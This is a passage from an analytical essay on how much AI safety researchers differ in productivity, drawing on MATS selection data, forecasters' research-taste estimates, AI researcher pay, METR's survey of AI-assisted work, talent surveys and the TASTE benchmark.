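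### Selection into AI safety

MATS has the most informative data on choosing AI safety researchers. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 programme, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses of the programme's records. A language model screened out applicants clearly below a minimum standard, and language models then graded the rest. For empirical research, the score was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

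During the programme, mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The analysis *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used application data to predict these ratings in three earlier cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. The data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings.

Those figures are too high, because a regression with many predictors and few people fits some of the noise. The analysis seems to use five predictors for the first cohort and nine for the other two. On average, that many random predictors would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variance. After the standard adjustment, the actual predictors explain roughly 0%, 23% and 12%, which correspond to correlations of 0, 0.48 and 0.34.

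The correlations could be considerably higher among all applicants, since these fellows had already passed a severe selection. If MATS picked 120 people from 2,200 by score alone, a correlation of 0.5 in the whole pool would fall to 0.21 among those admitted. On the other hand, the mentors had helped choose the fellows they rated, and a good first impression might have influenced both judgements. *MATS fellow selection* also finds that the four ratings mostly move together, which suggests that mentors form one overall opinion of each fellow.

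The clearest negative finding is that fellows' scores on a standard coding test had little correlation with their mentors' ratings. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, even though a successful applicant had outscored an unsuccessful one 70 to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. The analysis treats this as significant evidence against using the test to score applicants.

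Selection could produce the same result even if the test works. A poor coder gets into MATS only by being impressive in other ways, so among fellows the weak coders tend to be strong elsewhere. In one cohort, coding scores correlated at −0.33 with both knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Coding skill probably doesn't make people less knowledgeable about AI safety, but a trade-off at admission would explain the negative correlations.

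MATS also compared its scores with results from an independent five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI gave to some applicants. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 among the 87 who completed the test, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26. If earlier screening had cut the spread of scores to 40% of its original size, the upper end of that interval would correspond to a correlation of about 0.56 in the whole pool, so the result rules out very little.

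Applications seemed to predict whether fellows later published. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports a 72 to 78% chance that its model ranks a fellow who published above one who did not. But it tests the model on the same 21 to 87 fellows used to build it, so the true figure is lower. In the two latest cohorts, the most useful predictor was the applicant's previous publication record, much as in physics.

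A newer test measures research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments. In *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 47% of the applicants who exceeded expectations on the test received a ranking from at least one mentor, compared with 12% of those who fell below expectations. The test could add useful information because its correlation with the main application score was only 0.03. Two unrelated signals that each have a correlation of 0.3 with log ability have a combined correlation of 0.42, which with σ = 1 would raise the multiple at the 99th percentile from 2.0 to 2.7. But so far the test has predicted only mentors' choices, and the mentors may have known the results.

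Experienced researchers' first impressions may be no better than formal applications. For *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, an anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people from past meetings and rated how promising each had seemed then and seemed now. The average rating hardly changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two people who now seemed most promising had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

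Most of the ratings were between 5 and 8, so 1.37 is a large change. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was about 0.35 if both had a standard deviation of 1.2, but only 0.06 if both had a standard deviation of 1.0. The senior researcher reconstructed the original ratings from memory, which could have made them look better or worse than they were.

The same post includes the experience of Beth Barnes, who then ran the evaluations project at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. An AI lab had earlier discussed firing her because colleagues weren't excited about her work. As a manager, she felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials, because she cared more about how fast people would improve than about what they could already do. Her story is weak evidence of how often employers misjudge people, because the post collected examples of researchers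 who succeeded after setbacks.

No AI safety fellowship appears to have published a comparison of applicants' scores with their later work that includes the applicants it rejected. Such a study would be fairly simple. A fellowship would keep every applicant's score and take a random sample across the whole range. After three to five years, judges who knew neither the scores nor who had been admitted would rate each person's best work. A random sample of about 140 applicants would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.3 with reasonable confidence. A sample of only admitted applicants would need about 870 people if the fellowship were as selective as MATS.

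The fellowship itself may improve people's work, which would exaggerate how well the scores predict. Awarding some places by lottery would separate the fellowship's effect from the scores' predictive power, but mentors might not want fellows they hadn't chosen. An easier approach would be to estimate what the fellowship adds by comparing people just above and just below the cut-off score, and then subtract it.

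### A few apparent stars or many people

Whether a funder should concentrate its money depends on how much the candidates who look best cost. If all candidates cost the same, the funder should take the one with the best signal, even if the signal is weak. With ρ = 0.1 and σ = 1, a candidate with a signal at the 99th percentile is still worth 26% more than one with a median signal.

A weak signal is a much worse reason to pay a premium. A person at the 99th percentile of the signal is worth as much as four typical researchers only if ρσ is at least 0.6. That requires a ρ of at least 0.6 if σ is 1, and almost 0.7 if σ is 0.87, as it is for physicists' career citations. The MATS data give no evidence that anyone can judge newcomers that well. Judging by the physicists, predictions about established researchers with several well-received papers might come close.

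An employer can use the same reasoning to decide how long to wait for a better candidate. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a candidate at the 99th percentile of the signal has 1.7 times the expected ability of one at the 90th. If the work has to end three years from now, an employer who could hire the 90th-percentile candidate today should wait at most about 15 months for the 99th-percentile one.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could use reviewers only to identify the best 20% of applications, and then fund some of those at random. *Research Funding* uses the same reanalysis to argue for a modified lottery. This would save reviewers' time, but it would also discard some of the information in their scores. On the fitted line, funding the better-scoring half of the top 20% would yield about 48 more citations per grant than choosing among them at random. A lottery makes more sense when scoring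 takes a lot of work than when the funder already has the scores.

Funding many people is also the only reliable way to include the best one. In a field of 600, a funder with a signal of ρ = 0.7 would have to support about the top 10 people by signal to have an even chance of including the person with the greatest ability. The number rises to almost 40 with ρ = 0.5 and more than 100 with ρ = 0.3. Hardly any funder of AI safety research could afford to support 100 people generously for years.

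A funder can instead start with many small grants and then give larger ones to the people whose work turns out well. MATS already does something similar by offering some fellows an extension of six months or more after a summer's work. If research on AI safety resembled physics, going from one paper to five would raise the correlation between a person's record and their Q from 0.43 to 0.66. The expected Q of someone with a 99th-percentile record would rise from 1.6 to 2.0 times that of someone with a median record. The disadvantage is that five papers could take longer to write than a hot streak lasts.

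## How much AI researchers differ: research taste, pay and the effect of AI assistants

Two kinds of evidence tell us more directly about AI researchers than physicists' citations do. Forecasters who study how fast AI could improve have estimated how much better the best AI researchers are than ordinary ones. The salaries AI companies set also give some indication of how large the companies believe this difference is.

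### Research taste

Good judgement about what to try matters most when each attempt takes a lot of resources. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, divides taste into two skills. Strategic taste means noticing which anomalies deserve investigation and which problems matter. Tactical taste means designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results. A person could be much better at one than the other, and *TastyBench* lists the relationship between them as an open question.

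The most explicit estimate of how much researchers differ comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI systems will take over AI research and what will follow. The model multiplies the rate at which a company runs experiments by the average taste of its researchers, meaning how valuable the experiments they pick are. In the model, taste has a log-normal distribution, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile picks experiments worth 3.7 times as much as those the median researcher picks.

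The 99.9th percentile lies 3.09 standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve, so σ is

ln(3.7) / 3.09 ≈ 0.42

and the researcher at the 99th percentile has exp(2.33 × 0.42), or about 2.7 times, the median researcher's taste.

The figure of 3.7 depends a lot on judgement. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. An earlier version of this parameter appears in AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. For *Takeoff Forecast*, the part of AI 2027 that deals with the speed of AI research, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary companies, one where everybody is as good as the company's best researcher and one where everybody is as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research in the first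 company would go 6.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers.

Choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25 in that estimate. That leaves a factor of about 1.9 for everything else, such as writing code and keeping experiments running.

The forecasters also asked 12 people about the shape of the distribution. If taste is log-normally distributed, each additional standard deviation multiplies it by the same factor throughout the distribution. With the model's numbers, the 90th percentile is 1.7 times the median, and the best researcher in a thousand is 2.2 times the 90th percentile. The answers fitted this pattern: between the 90th percentile and the top, taste rose per standard deviation at 1.01 times its rate between the median and the top if the population was 1,000, and at 0.95 times that rate if it was 100. Twelve people's impressions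 can't establish the shape of a distribution, but these give no sign that the best researchers are further ahead than a log-normal distribution would predict.

In a 2026 update, the model's three forecasters put the multiple at 4, 4 and 4.35. One of them had raised his figure from 3.7 after seeing early results from a new evaluation of research taste.

This table converts the estimates to a common scale. It treats "the best" in a company as the best of a thousand people.

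| Estimate | 99.9th percentile ÷ median | Implied σ | 99th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 survey, choice of experiments only | 3.25 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 3.7 | 0.42 | 2.7 |
| AI Futures Model, highest 2026 estimate | 4.35 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| AI 2027 survey, research speed as a whole | 6.25 | 0.59 | 4.0 |
| Physicists' personal factor Q | 4.1 | 0.46 | 2.9 |

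The estimates of taste are similar to those of Q, but the two measure different things. Q is calculated from citations, so it includes the advantages of reputation and collaborators. The taste estimates are guesses about the value of the experiments a person would choose inside one company, with the same computers and colleagues as everyone else. There is no reason to expect the two to have the same spread, so their agreement adds little support to either.

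Leading AI companies also hire selectively, so their staff are more alike than researchers in the wider field. If these staff are the top tenth of a field in which taste is log-normally distributed, a multiple of 2.7 among them would correspond to about 4.9 in the whole field. AI safety researchers work at small nonprofits and universities as well as at these companies, so the multiple for taste in AI safety could well be between those two figures.

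### From a company of stars to a single star

The AI 2027 survey asked about whole companies, so its answers don't translate directly into the value of one person. Kokotajlo and Lifland used it to estimate how much faster a real company would go if everyone in it became as good as the best. Because a real company already has some excellent people, they assumed that the change would capture half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, which gave 2.5 (2.5 × 2.5 is 6.25). Their estimate implies that a real company is already 2.5 times as fast as one made up entirely of median researchers.

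The AI Futures Model, by contrast, averages everyone's taste, which implies that a real company has only exp(0.42²/2), or 1.09, times as much taste as an all-median one. If we halve the survey's 3.25 for choice of experiments in the same way, a real company should have 1.8 times as much. The figures differ because the two calculations assume different amounts of influence by the best people over everyone else's work.

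One reader of the model objected to the averaging for this reason. He argued that the top few people in a company add more than their share of an average because they set research directions for many others. If a company of 1,000 researchers replaces its 99.9th-percentile researcher with a median one, average taste falls by 0.25% if the departing researcher chose only their own experiments. If they also chose experiments for 50 colleagues of median taste, who now have to rely on their own judgement, it falls by about 11%.

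The loss is much smaller if someone nearly as good takes over. The second-best person in the company has about 3.4 times the median taste. If that person chooses for the 50 colleagues, average taste falls by only 1.5%. The model's developers accepted the objection. They had planned to replace the average but ran out of time.

Tom Davidson, who makes similar forecasts, converts better researchers into an equivalent number of extra ones. The AI Futures Project considers this a much less natural unit than taste, and it can give strange results. In one of Davidson's examples, making a workforce one standard deviation more able speeds up research 1.5 times, as much as tripling its size would. At that rate, matching a 6.25-fold speed-up would take about 140 times as many median researchers. Davidson uses the conversion as an accounting device. He recognizes that no company could make use of so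 many researchers, and that perhaps no number of average people could match a genius.

He has also used the AI 2027 survey to check his own assumptions. His model implied that AI researchers trained with ten times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would make progress 4 times as fast. When he calculated the same quantity from the survey and another forecaster's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one, he got only 2.2, and concluded that he might have given too much weight to ability. It is easy to use the wrong survey figure in this calculation. He first entered 2.5, from *Takeoff Forecast*, until a reader pointed out that he needed the comparison between the two imaginary companies, which is 6.25.

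Davidson suspects the survey misses something at the very top. The best researcher alive can find ideas that nobody else would, so the step from the tenth-best researcher to the best might speed up research as much as the step from the median to the top. The 12 people who answered the question about shape don't seem to agree.

### Why a small edge can earn a large salary

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite salaries as evidence that researchers differ greatly. Pay has an advantage over a survey of eight friends, because employers are spending their own money. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures for annual pay: about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, about $1 million for most researchers at leading companies, and more than $30 million for the stars. By those figures, a star earns about 30 times as much as an ordinary colleague and 600 times as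 much as a postdoc.

It is tempting to read these as multiples of ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argues that we should expect large differences in pay even if the stars were only slightly better than everyone else. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It requires two conditions:

1. One person's work can reach a very large market.
2. A larger quantity of slightly worse work is a poor substitute for the best.

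Film actors meet the first condition, but truck drivers don't, because a driver can make only one delivery at a time. In American wage data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4. Sprinters meet the second condition because a country can't enter two slower runners in place of a fast one.

AI researchers meet both conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, so one improvement to the model behind it reaches all of them at once. Leading companies are also short of computing power, which limits how many experiments they can run however many people they hire.

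Epoch AI illustrates the second condition with a laboratory that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star gets insights from three of the ten, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't produce a third insight, because the laboratory can still run only ten experiments, so it has to hire the star to get one.

Suppose an insight is worth $100 million to a laboratory and a very good researcher earns $1 million. If rival laboratories bid for a star who produces one more insight than that researcher, the star's pay could rise to almost $101 million. Someone who is 1.5 times as productive would then earn about a hundred times as much.

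The example's conclusion depends heavily on its assumption that all the very good researchers would choose the same experiments. Suppose instead that researchers estimate the value of each possible experiment with some error, and the laboratory runs the 10% that look best. If the star's estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the true values and a very good researcher's have 0.4, the star's choices beat the average experiment by 1.5 times as much as the very good researcher's do, which is the same advantage as in Epoch AI's example. But the average of three very good researchers' estimates also has a correlation of 0.6 if their errors are independent, so together they choose as well as the star and cost much less.

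They can do this only if they make different mistakes. If they all share half of the variance in their errors, perhaps because they trained in the same place and read the same papers, the correlation never gets above 0.53, even with a thousand people. Kokotajlo and Lifland worry about shared blind spots in a workforce of identical AI researchers, and guess that these could slow it by 5% to more than 70%.

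The second condition is probably weaker in AI safety than in the rest of AI research, because less of the work depends on huge experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 0.6 times their present speed. For researchers at the leading AI companies, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess 0.4. Where computing power isn't the main constraint, a second good researcher can run a second set of experiments.

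A star's advantage over an ordinary researcher can also grow as a field gets more crowded. Epoch AI describes a model of AI research by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which each researcher finds new ideas in proportion to how many are left within reach, so the value of adding another researcher of the same quality falls exponentially. Suppose that ordinary researchers can reach 100 ideas, that a star can reach those and 20 more, and that each person finds about 5% of the ideas left within their reach. After ten ordinary researchers have worked on the problem, a star adds 1.3 times as much as an eleventh ordinary researcher would. After 60, the same star adds 5 times as much as a sixty-first would.

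By this reasoning, a top researcher is worth most in areas of AI safety where many competent people have already taken the easier problems. In a neglected area, an ordinary newcomer would do almost as well as a top researcher.

### What AI researchers earn

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has much better data on pay than news reports and ballpark estimates. It mat

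ches researchers who had published AI papers to American employment records, and so has the earnings of 42,000 researchers between 2001 and 2021. Earnings at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars.

Typical earnings changed far less. Men who did AI research in industry earned about $120,000 on average in the first decade of the data and $158,000 in the second. These are averages of logarithms, which suits the comparison because for a log-normal distribution they give the median. The top researcher in industry in 2021 thus earned about 12 times as much as the typical man there had earned over the previous decade. In academia, the same calculation gives a multiple of about 4. (Both are a little rough, since they compare one year with an average of eleven.)

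If pay measured ability, ability would have to be far more unequal among researchers in industry than among those in universities, and far more unequal than it was in industry in 2001. Some of this could be true. The best academics may have left for industry, and Akcigit and colleagues find that the share of academics who leave each year rose by about half. But it seems more likely that the market for the same ability grew than that top ability in industry more than tripled in twenty years while typical ability rose by a third.

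Evidence from job changes also suggests that differences in pay don't match differences in skill. Academics who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more than comparable academics who moved to another university, and their skills presumably didn't improve by that much.

These figures leave out a good deal of top pay. The employment records include wages and exercised stock options, but not unexercised options or capital gains. They also end in 2021, before companies began offering individual researchers pay packages that news reports have put at $100 million.

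Three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing about 65% fewer papers than they would have otherwise, and more than six times as many patents. Many AI safety researchers work at AI companies, so a count of papers per author would make them look less productive than university researchers who are no better. If a third of the field published at a third of the rate they otherwise would for this reason alone, paper counts would vary widely even among people of identical ability.

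So a hundredfold gap in pay shows that employers think the better-paid person is better at something they value, and that they can't get the same thing by hiring several cheaper people. It is very little evidence of how much better that person is. The laboratory with ten experiments, for example, would pay a hundred times as much for a 1.5-fold edge. Epoch AI adds other reasons for high pay that have little to do with research ability. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Companies that see themselves in a race will pay for anything that slightly improves their chances. They may also overestimate how much the best people matter.

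Pay is an even less reliable guide to a researcher's value for AI safety, because companies pay for benefits that they can turn into revenue or a lead over their rivals. A lower risk of extinction benefits everyone, including people who will never be customers, and no employer can charge them all for it. Trade secrets about how to train a larger model are worth a great deal to a competitor and probably nothing to a safety project. Epoch AI compares the race for researchers to high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster than each other, with almost no benefit to society. A researcher who mainly helps one company overtake another could be very well paid and do nothing for safety, or make things worse.

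Pay is still some evidence of a researcher's ability. Experimental safety research needs much the same judgement about what to try as other AI research, so someone whom several companies are competing to hire is likely to be good at it. A funder could reasonably count a large commercial offer in a researcher's favour, but would be foolish to use its size to estimate how many times more that researcher would achieve than a median one.

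### What AI assistants do to the gap

Most of the evidence comes from a time when researchers did their own coding. AI assistants could narrow the differences between researchers by doing the tasks that weaker ones do badly. They could also widen those differences, because a person with good judgement can now direct far more work.

As a rough estimate from the AI 2027 survey, the multiple would fall from 6.25 to 3.25 if AI systems did everything except choose experiments, and did it equally well for everybody, because the factor of 1.9 for implementation would disappear. The multiple would fall further if AI systems could also supply taste. If everyone had an assistant with the taste of a 90th-percentile researcher, the median researcher would follow its advice, and a 99th-percentile researcher would be only 1.6 times as good as the median one, based on the AI Futures Model's distribution.

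That may happen soon. Preliminary results from the evaluation that led to the 2026 update suggest that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, matches human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. *TastyBench* found that models from late 2025 were poor at predicting which of 38 papers on reinforcement learning would gain citations fastest, but it did not test people, who might have done just as badly. Problems in AI safety often lack checkable answers, so human judgement could keep its advantage there for longer.

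The argument that AI assistants will widen the gap between researchers depends on who gets the resources. Epoch AI expects that as research turns into managing large numbers of AI agents, people with deep intuition and management experience will gain the most. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe how this might happen. They guess that if a company gave its most valuable team five times as much computing power today, the team would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because people would still need time to write the code. With the same increase and AI systems that could code far faster than any human, the team might work almost five times as fast.

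The effect on inequality depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a team's progress is t × n^λ, where t is the taste of its leader, n is its share of computing power and λ lies between 0 and 1. To make total progress as large as possible, the company should divide its computing power in proportion to

t^(1/(1 − λ))

and each team's progress is then proportional to the same quantity. Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about the present corresponds to a λ of about 0.25. A leader with 3.25 times the median taste should get 4.8 times as much computing power as a median leader, and will make 4.8 times as much progress. At λ = 0.5 the figure is 10.6. As λ approaches 1, the company should give nearly everything to its best team.

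But much of that larger multiple comes from the computing power, which other teams would have used if the star hadn't been there. If a star with a large budget makes ten times as much progress as a typical researcher, a funder shouldn't conclude that the star would be ten times as productive on a typical budget.

The largest recent survey can't show which of these effects is larger. Between February and April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, how much AI tools had changed their work. Their median estimates were that AI multiplied the value they produced by 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded, and their speed by 3.

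METR prefers the questions about value because AI leads people to do tasks that weren't worth the effort before. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but hardly matters to the project. The dashboard would count as a large gain in speed but a small gain in value.

All of these figures are people's own estimates, and people are bad at making them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. A later experiment measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which is probably too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Neither experiment measured research judgement.

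METR's own staff, who know these results well, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. People who used AI more, had used it for longer or worked at startups reported larger gains. METR doesn't break down the gains by research ability, so the survey doesn't show whether stronger or weaker researchers benefit more.

The survey does show that reported gains vary widely. Seven people, or 2% of the sample, gave answers of 10 times or more to at least two of the questions about value. If gains are log-normal with a median of 2 times, that 2% share implies a σ of about 0.8, nearly as large as the spread in physicists' career citations. METR could check public work by two of the seven and is confident that both exaggerated, so the true spread is surely smaller.

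Even so, gains that differ between people tend to make output more unequal. If the logarithm of output without AI has a standard deviation of σ, the logarithm of the gain has a standard deviation of s, and the two have a correlation of r, the new variance is

σ² + s² + 2rσs

With σ = 1 and s = 0.4, half the spread in the reported gains, the multiple at the 99th percentile rises from 10 to 12 if the gains are unrelated to ability. AI narrows the gap only if r is below −s/(2σ), which is −0.2 here. Weaker researchers therefore have to gain enough more than stronger ones to outweigh the new differences between people who use AI well and people who use it badly.

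Even a survey that included questions about ability might misestimate r. If METR's staff reported small gains because they knew how easily people overestimate them, better researchers might also be more sceptical about their own gains. Weaker researchers would then appear to benefit more from AI even if everyone benefited equally. An experiment could avoid this by giving researchers of known ability similar problems with and without AI, and having judges rate the results without knowing who had used AI.

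## Asking experts to compare researchers and research

Salaries reflect what researchers are worth to the companies that bid for them, so a funder who wants to know their value to AI safety can instead ask people who know their work. One way to do this is expert elicitation, which means systematically collecting numerical judgements from informed people, usually because nobody can measure the quantity directly.

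An employer might estimate how much money would make up for losing an employee. A colleague might estimate how many hours of one researcher's work are worth an hour of another's. Judges can compare pieces of research two at a time, and an analyst can turn their answers into a ranking or a scale.

An exchange rate is the closest of these to the multiple a funder wants, and the funder could use it to weight people's time in quality-adjusted research years. But the rate depends on the size of the trade. An hour of Ada's advice might save Ben forty hours, while a year of her time might replace only three years of his, because she would have to do the routine work as well.

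### What employers would accept for losing someone

The best-known money values come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) asked leaders of the movement's organisations to think of a typical recent hire and say how much money they would need today "to make you indifferent about that person having to stop working" for them or anyone else for three years. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) asked a similar question about a recent hire not having been available to anyone for a further three years.

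The 2018 sample was 37 people, about two thirds of those invited, and some didn't answer every question. It included one person each from OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but many of the others worked on animal welfare, global poverty or building the movement.

| | Junior hire, 2017 | Junior hire, 2018 | Senior hire, 2017 | Senior hire, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
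| 10th percentile | $30,000 | $60,000 | $500,000 | $380,000 |
| Median | $250,000 | $450,000 | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Mean | $1.3 million | $1.05 million | $8.2 million | $7.4 million |
| 90th percentile | $1.0 million | $3.2 million | $19 million | $20 million |
| Number of answers | 23 | 26 | 24 | 27 |

A separate question in 2018 was how much Open Philanthropy, a large funder, should pay to add a person to the community who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were $350,000 and $8.2 million.

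None of these figures gives a researcher's value as a multiple of a median researcher's. In 2018, a senior hire was worth about seven times as much as a junior one, but that ratio compares jobs more than people, since the senior jobs were roles such as research director or chief executive and the junior ones included administrators and web developers.

The answers also vary widely. In 2018 the 90th percentile was about 53 times the 10th for both kinds of hire, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.5 if the answers are log-normal. Some of the variation must be real, because the organisations differed in size and purpose. Some was probably carelessness. 80,000 Hours noticed that many people had given 1/x instead of x as their answer to one of the harder questions in 2017.

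### Why the values were so far above salaries

A median of $3 million for three years is $1 million a year. A typical salary at these organisations was under $100,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *Recap* (2019). In principle the $1 million comes on top of the salary, since an employer stops paying someone who leaves.

Readers doubted that the organisations meant what they said. One commenter on *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018) called it a paradox that organisations said they needed talented people while many members of the movement couldn't get hired. 80,000 Hours, in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), acknowledged that the figures were hard to reconcile with the organisations' gradual hiring, which it estimated at roughly 30 to 50 people over the previous year.

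80,000 Hours later offered four explanations:

1. The estimates could simply be wrong, since most people had spent only a couple of minutes on them.
2. The people hired could be far better than the next-best applicants.
3. Organisations that raise money easily have little use for more of it, so they ask for a lot in exchange for a person.
4. Keeping an employee saves the cost of finding and training another.

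Only the second concerns how unequal people are. The third would produce a high figure even if every applicant were identical, because it reflects a low value placed on money, and so would the fourth. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell how much each one mattered and advised against relying on the numbers for career decisions. I think that advice is right, and it applies even more to inferring a multiple from them.

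Even the second explanation needs care, because subtracting costs exaggerates differences in output. In an example from *Recap*, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would use $100,000 of a manager's time, leaving net values of $50,000, $10,000 and zero. The first candidate produces 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much to the employer. That is a good reason for an organisation short of managers to be selective, but it isn't evidence that the first candidate does five times as much research.

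### The first choice against the second

80,000 Hours drafted a better question, in which a genie offers an employer either a new applicant as far ahead of the next best as the last hire appeared to be, or a sum of money for any cause the employer likes. Moss and Sleegers (2025) later took up the idea of comparing applicants directly in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*. With the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, they asked 25 people at a meeting of organisations that support the movement how much money would make up for hiring the second-choice applicant instead of the first, and how much for leaving the post empty.

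| | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second (mean) | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice instead of nobody (mean) | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

If hiring nobody is worth zero, the second-choice senior applicant is worth about $995,000 and the first choice 1.46 times as much. The typical respondent saw a smaller difference. The median ratio between the two answers was 5 for junior posts, which makes the first choice worth 1.25 times as much as the second, and 4 for senior posts, which makes the first choice worth 1.33 times as much.

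Those multiples compare adjacent applicants at the top of a list, so they imply a larger gap between a top applicant and the median one. Among 20 applicants whose apparent ability follows a bell curve, the best is on average 0.46 standard deviations ahead of the second. If every 0.46 standard deviations multiplies value by 1.25 to 1.46, someone at the 99th percentile of apparent ability is worth 3 to 7 times the median applicant. With 100 applicants, the average gap is 0.36 standard deviations, so the same multiples imply that someone at the 99th percentile is worth 4 to 12 times the median.

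That range is compatible with almost everything else known about researchers, and it is probably too high. The respondents gave values net of costs, which inflates the ratios in the way *Recap* describes. They were also not AI safety employers, and Moss and Sleegers report that some found the questions hard to understand.

The published summaries of newer surveys of AI safety employers include no money values. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people who run organisations working on advanced AI said which candidates were hard to find: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers struggle to find people who can lead work independently. Both describe scarcity, which, like high pay, is weak evidence of how much people differ.

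### Turning comparisons into a scale

Comparing research is somewhat easier than comparing people, since a judge can read two papers side by side. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, has run experiments in which researchers compared pairs of works.

Suppose a judge says that paper A is worth 3 times as much as paper B, and B is worth 4 times as much as C. A should then be worth 12 times as much as C. If the judge compares A and C directly and says 6, the answers contradict each other by a factor of 2. An analyst can resolve this by finding the values whose logarithms fit all the answers as closely as possible. When the judge has compared every pair, the value of a paper is the geometric mean of its ratios to all the papers, including a ratio of 1 to itself:

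v_A = (1 × 3 × 6)^(1/3) ≈ 2.62

v_B = (1/3 × 1 × 4)^(1/3) ≈ 1.10

v_C = (1/6 × 1/4 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.35

The adjusted estimates put A at 2.4 times B, B at 3.2 times C, and A at 7.6 times C. To make the judge's answers consistent, the method changed each one by the same factor, 1.26. That factor measures how inconsistent the judge's original answers were, and an analyst can compare it with how much judges disagree with each other.

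Comparing every pair of 15 papers would take 105 comparisons, which is a lot of work. A chain of 14 comparisons would be enough to place all the papers on one scale, but errors accumulate along it. If each answer is typically wrong by a factor of 2, the ratio between the two ends is typically wrong by a factor of about 13. It is better to add some comparisons between papers that are far apart.

Judges often find it easier to say which of two papers is better than to say by how much. Analysts can turn these answers into scores by assuming that a judge prefers A to B with probability v_A/(v_A + v_B), where v_A and v_B are the papers' scores. If judges prefer A 77% of the time, A gets 3.3 times the score of B. But these scores measure how easily judges can tell papers apart, so they can rank researchers but can't show how many times better one is than another. For example, if every judge preferred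 a paper to an otherwise identical copy with one error in it, the ratio of their scores would be infinite.

### How far researchers agree about ideas

Baig, Joren and Benton collected such preferences for *TASTE* (2026) to test whether AI models can judge safety research. Their benchmark is also the best evidence on how much AI safety researchers agree about which ideas are promising.

Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each. They scored alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

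Baig and colleagues based the benchmark's questions on pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored one at least two points higher than the other. That researcher's preference became the reference answer. They limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 reference answers, and three supplied 79.

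Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts are 77% accurate on these pairs. They compared the reference answers with the scores of researchers who had rated the same proposals but had not discussed them with the person who set the answer. The figure covers 85 pairs, after leaving out seven ties. It depends somewhat on which pairs the limit removed, and removing pairs at random gave figures from 70% to 82%. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the reference answer 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

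The 77% measures agreement. If two judges are equally likely to be right and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², where q is the chance each is right. Agreement of 77% then means each is right 87% of the time. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree 77% of the time and be right much less often.

The pairs are also unusually easy. Among comparisons where a confident researcher had any preference, only about a sixth had a gap of two points. Before the discussions, researchers at all confidence levels agreed about proposals for the same question just 53% of the time.

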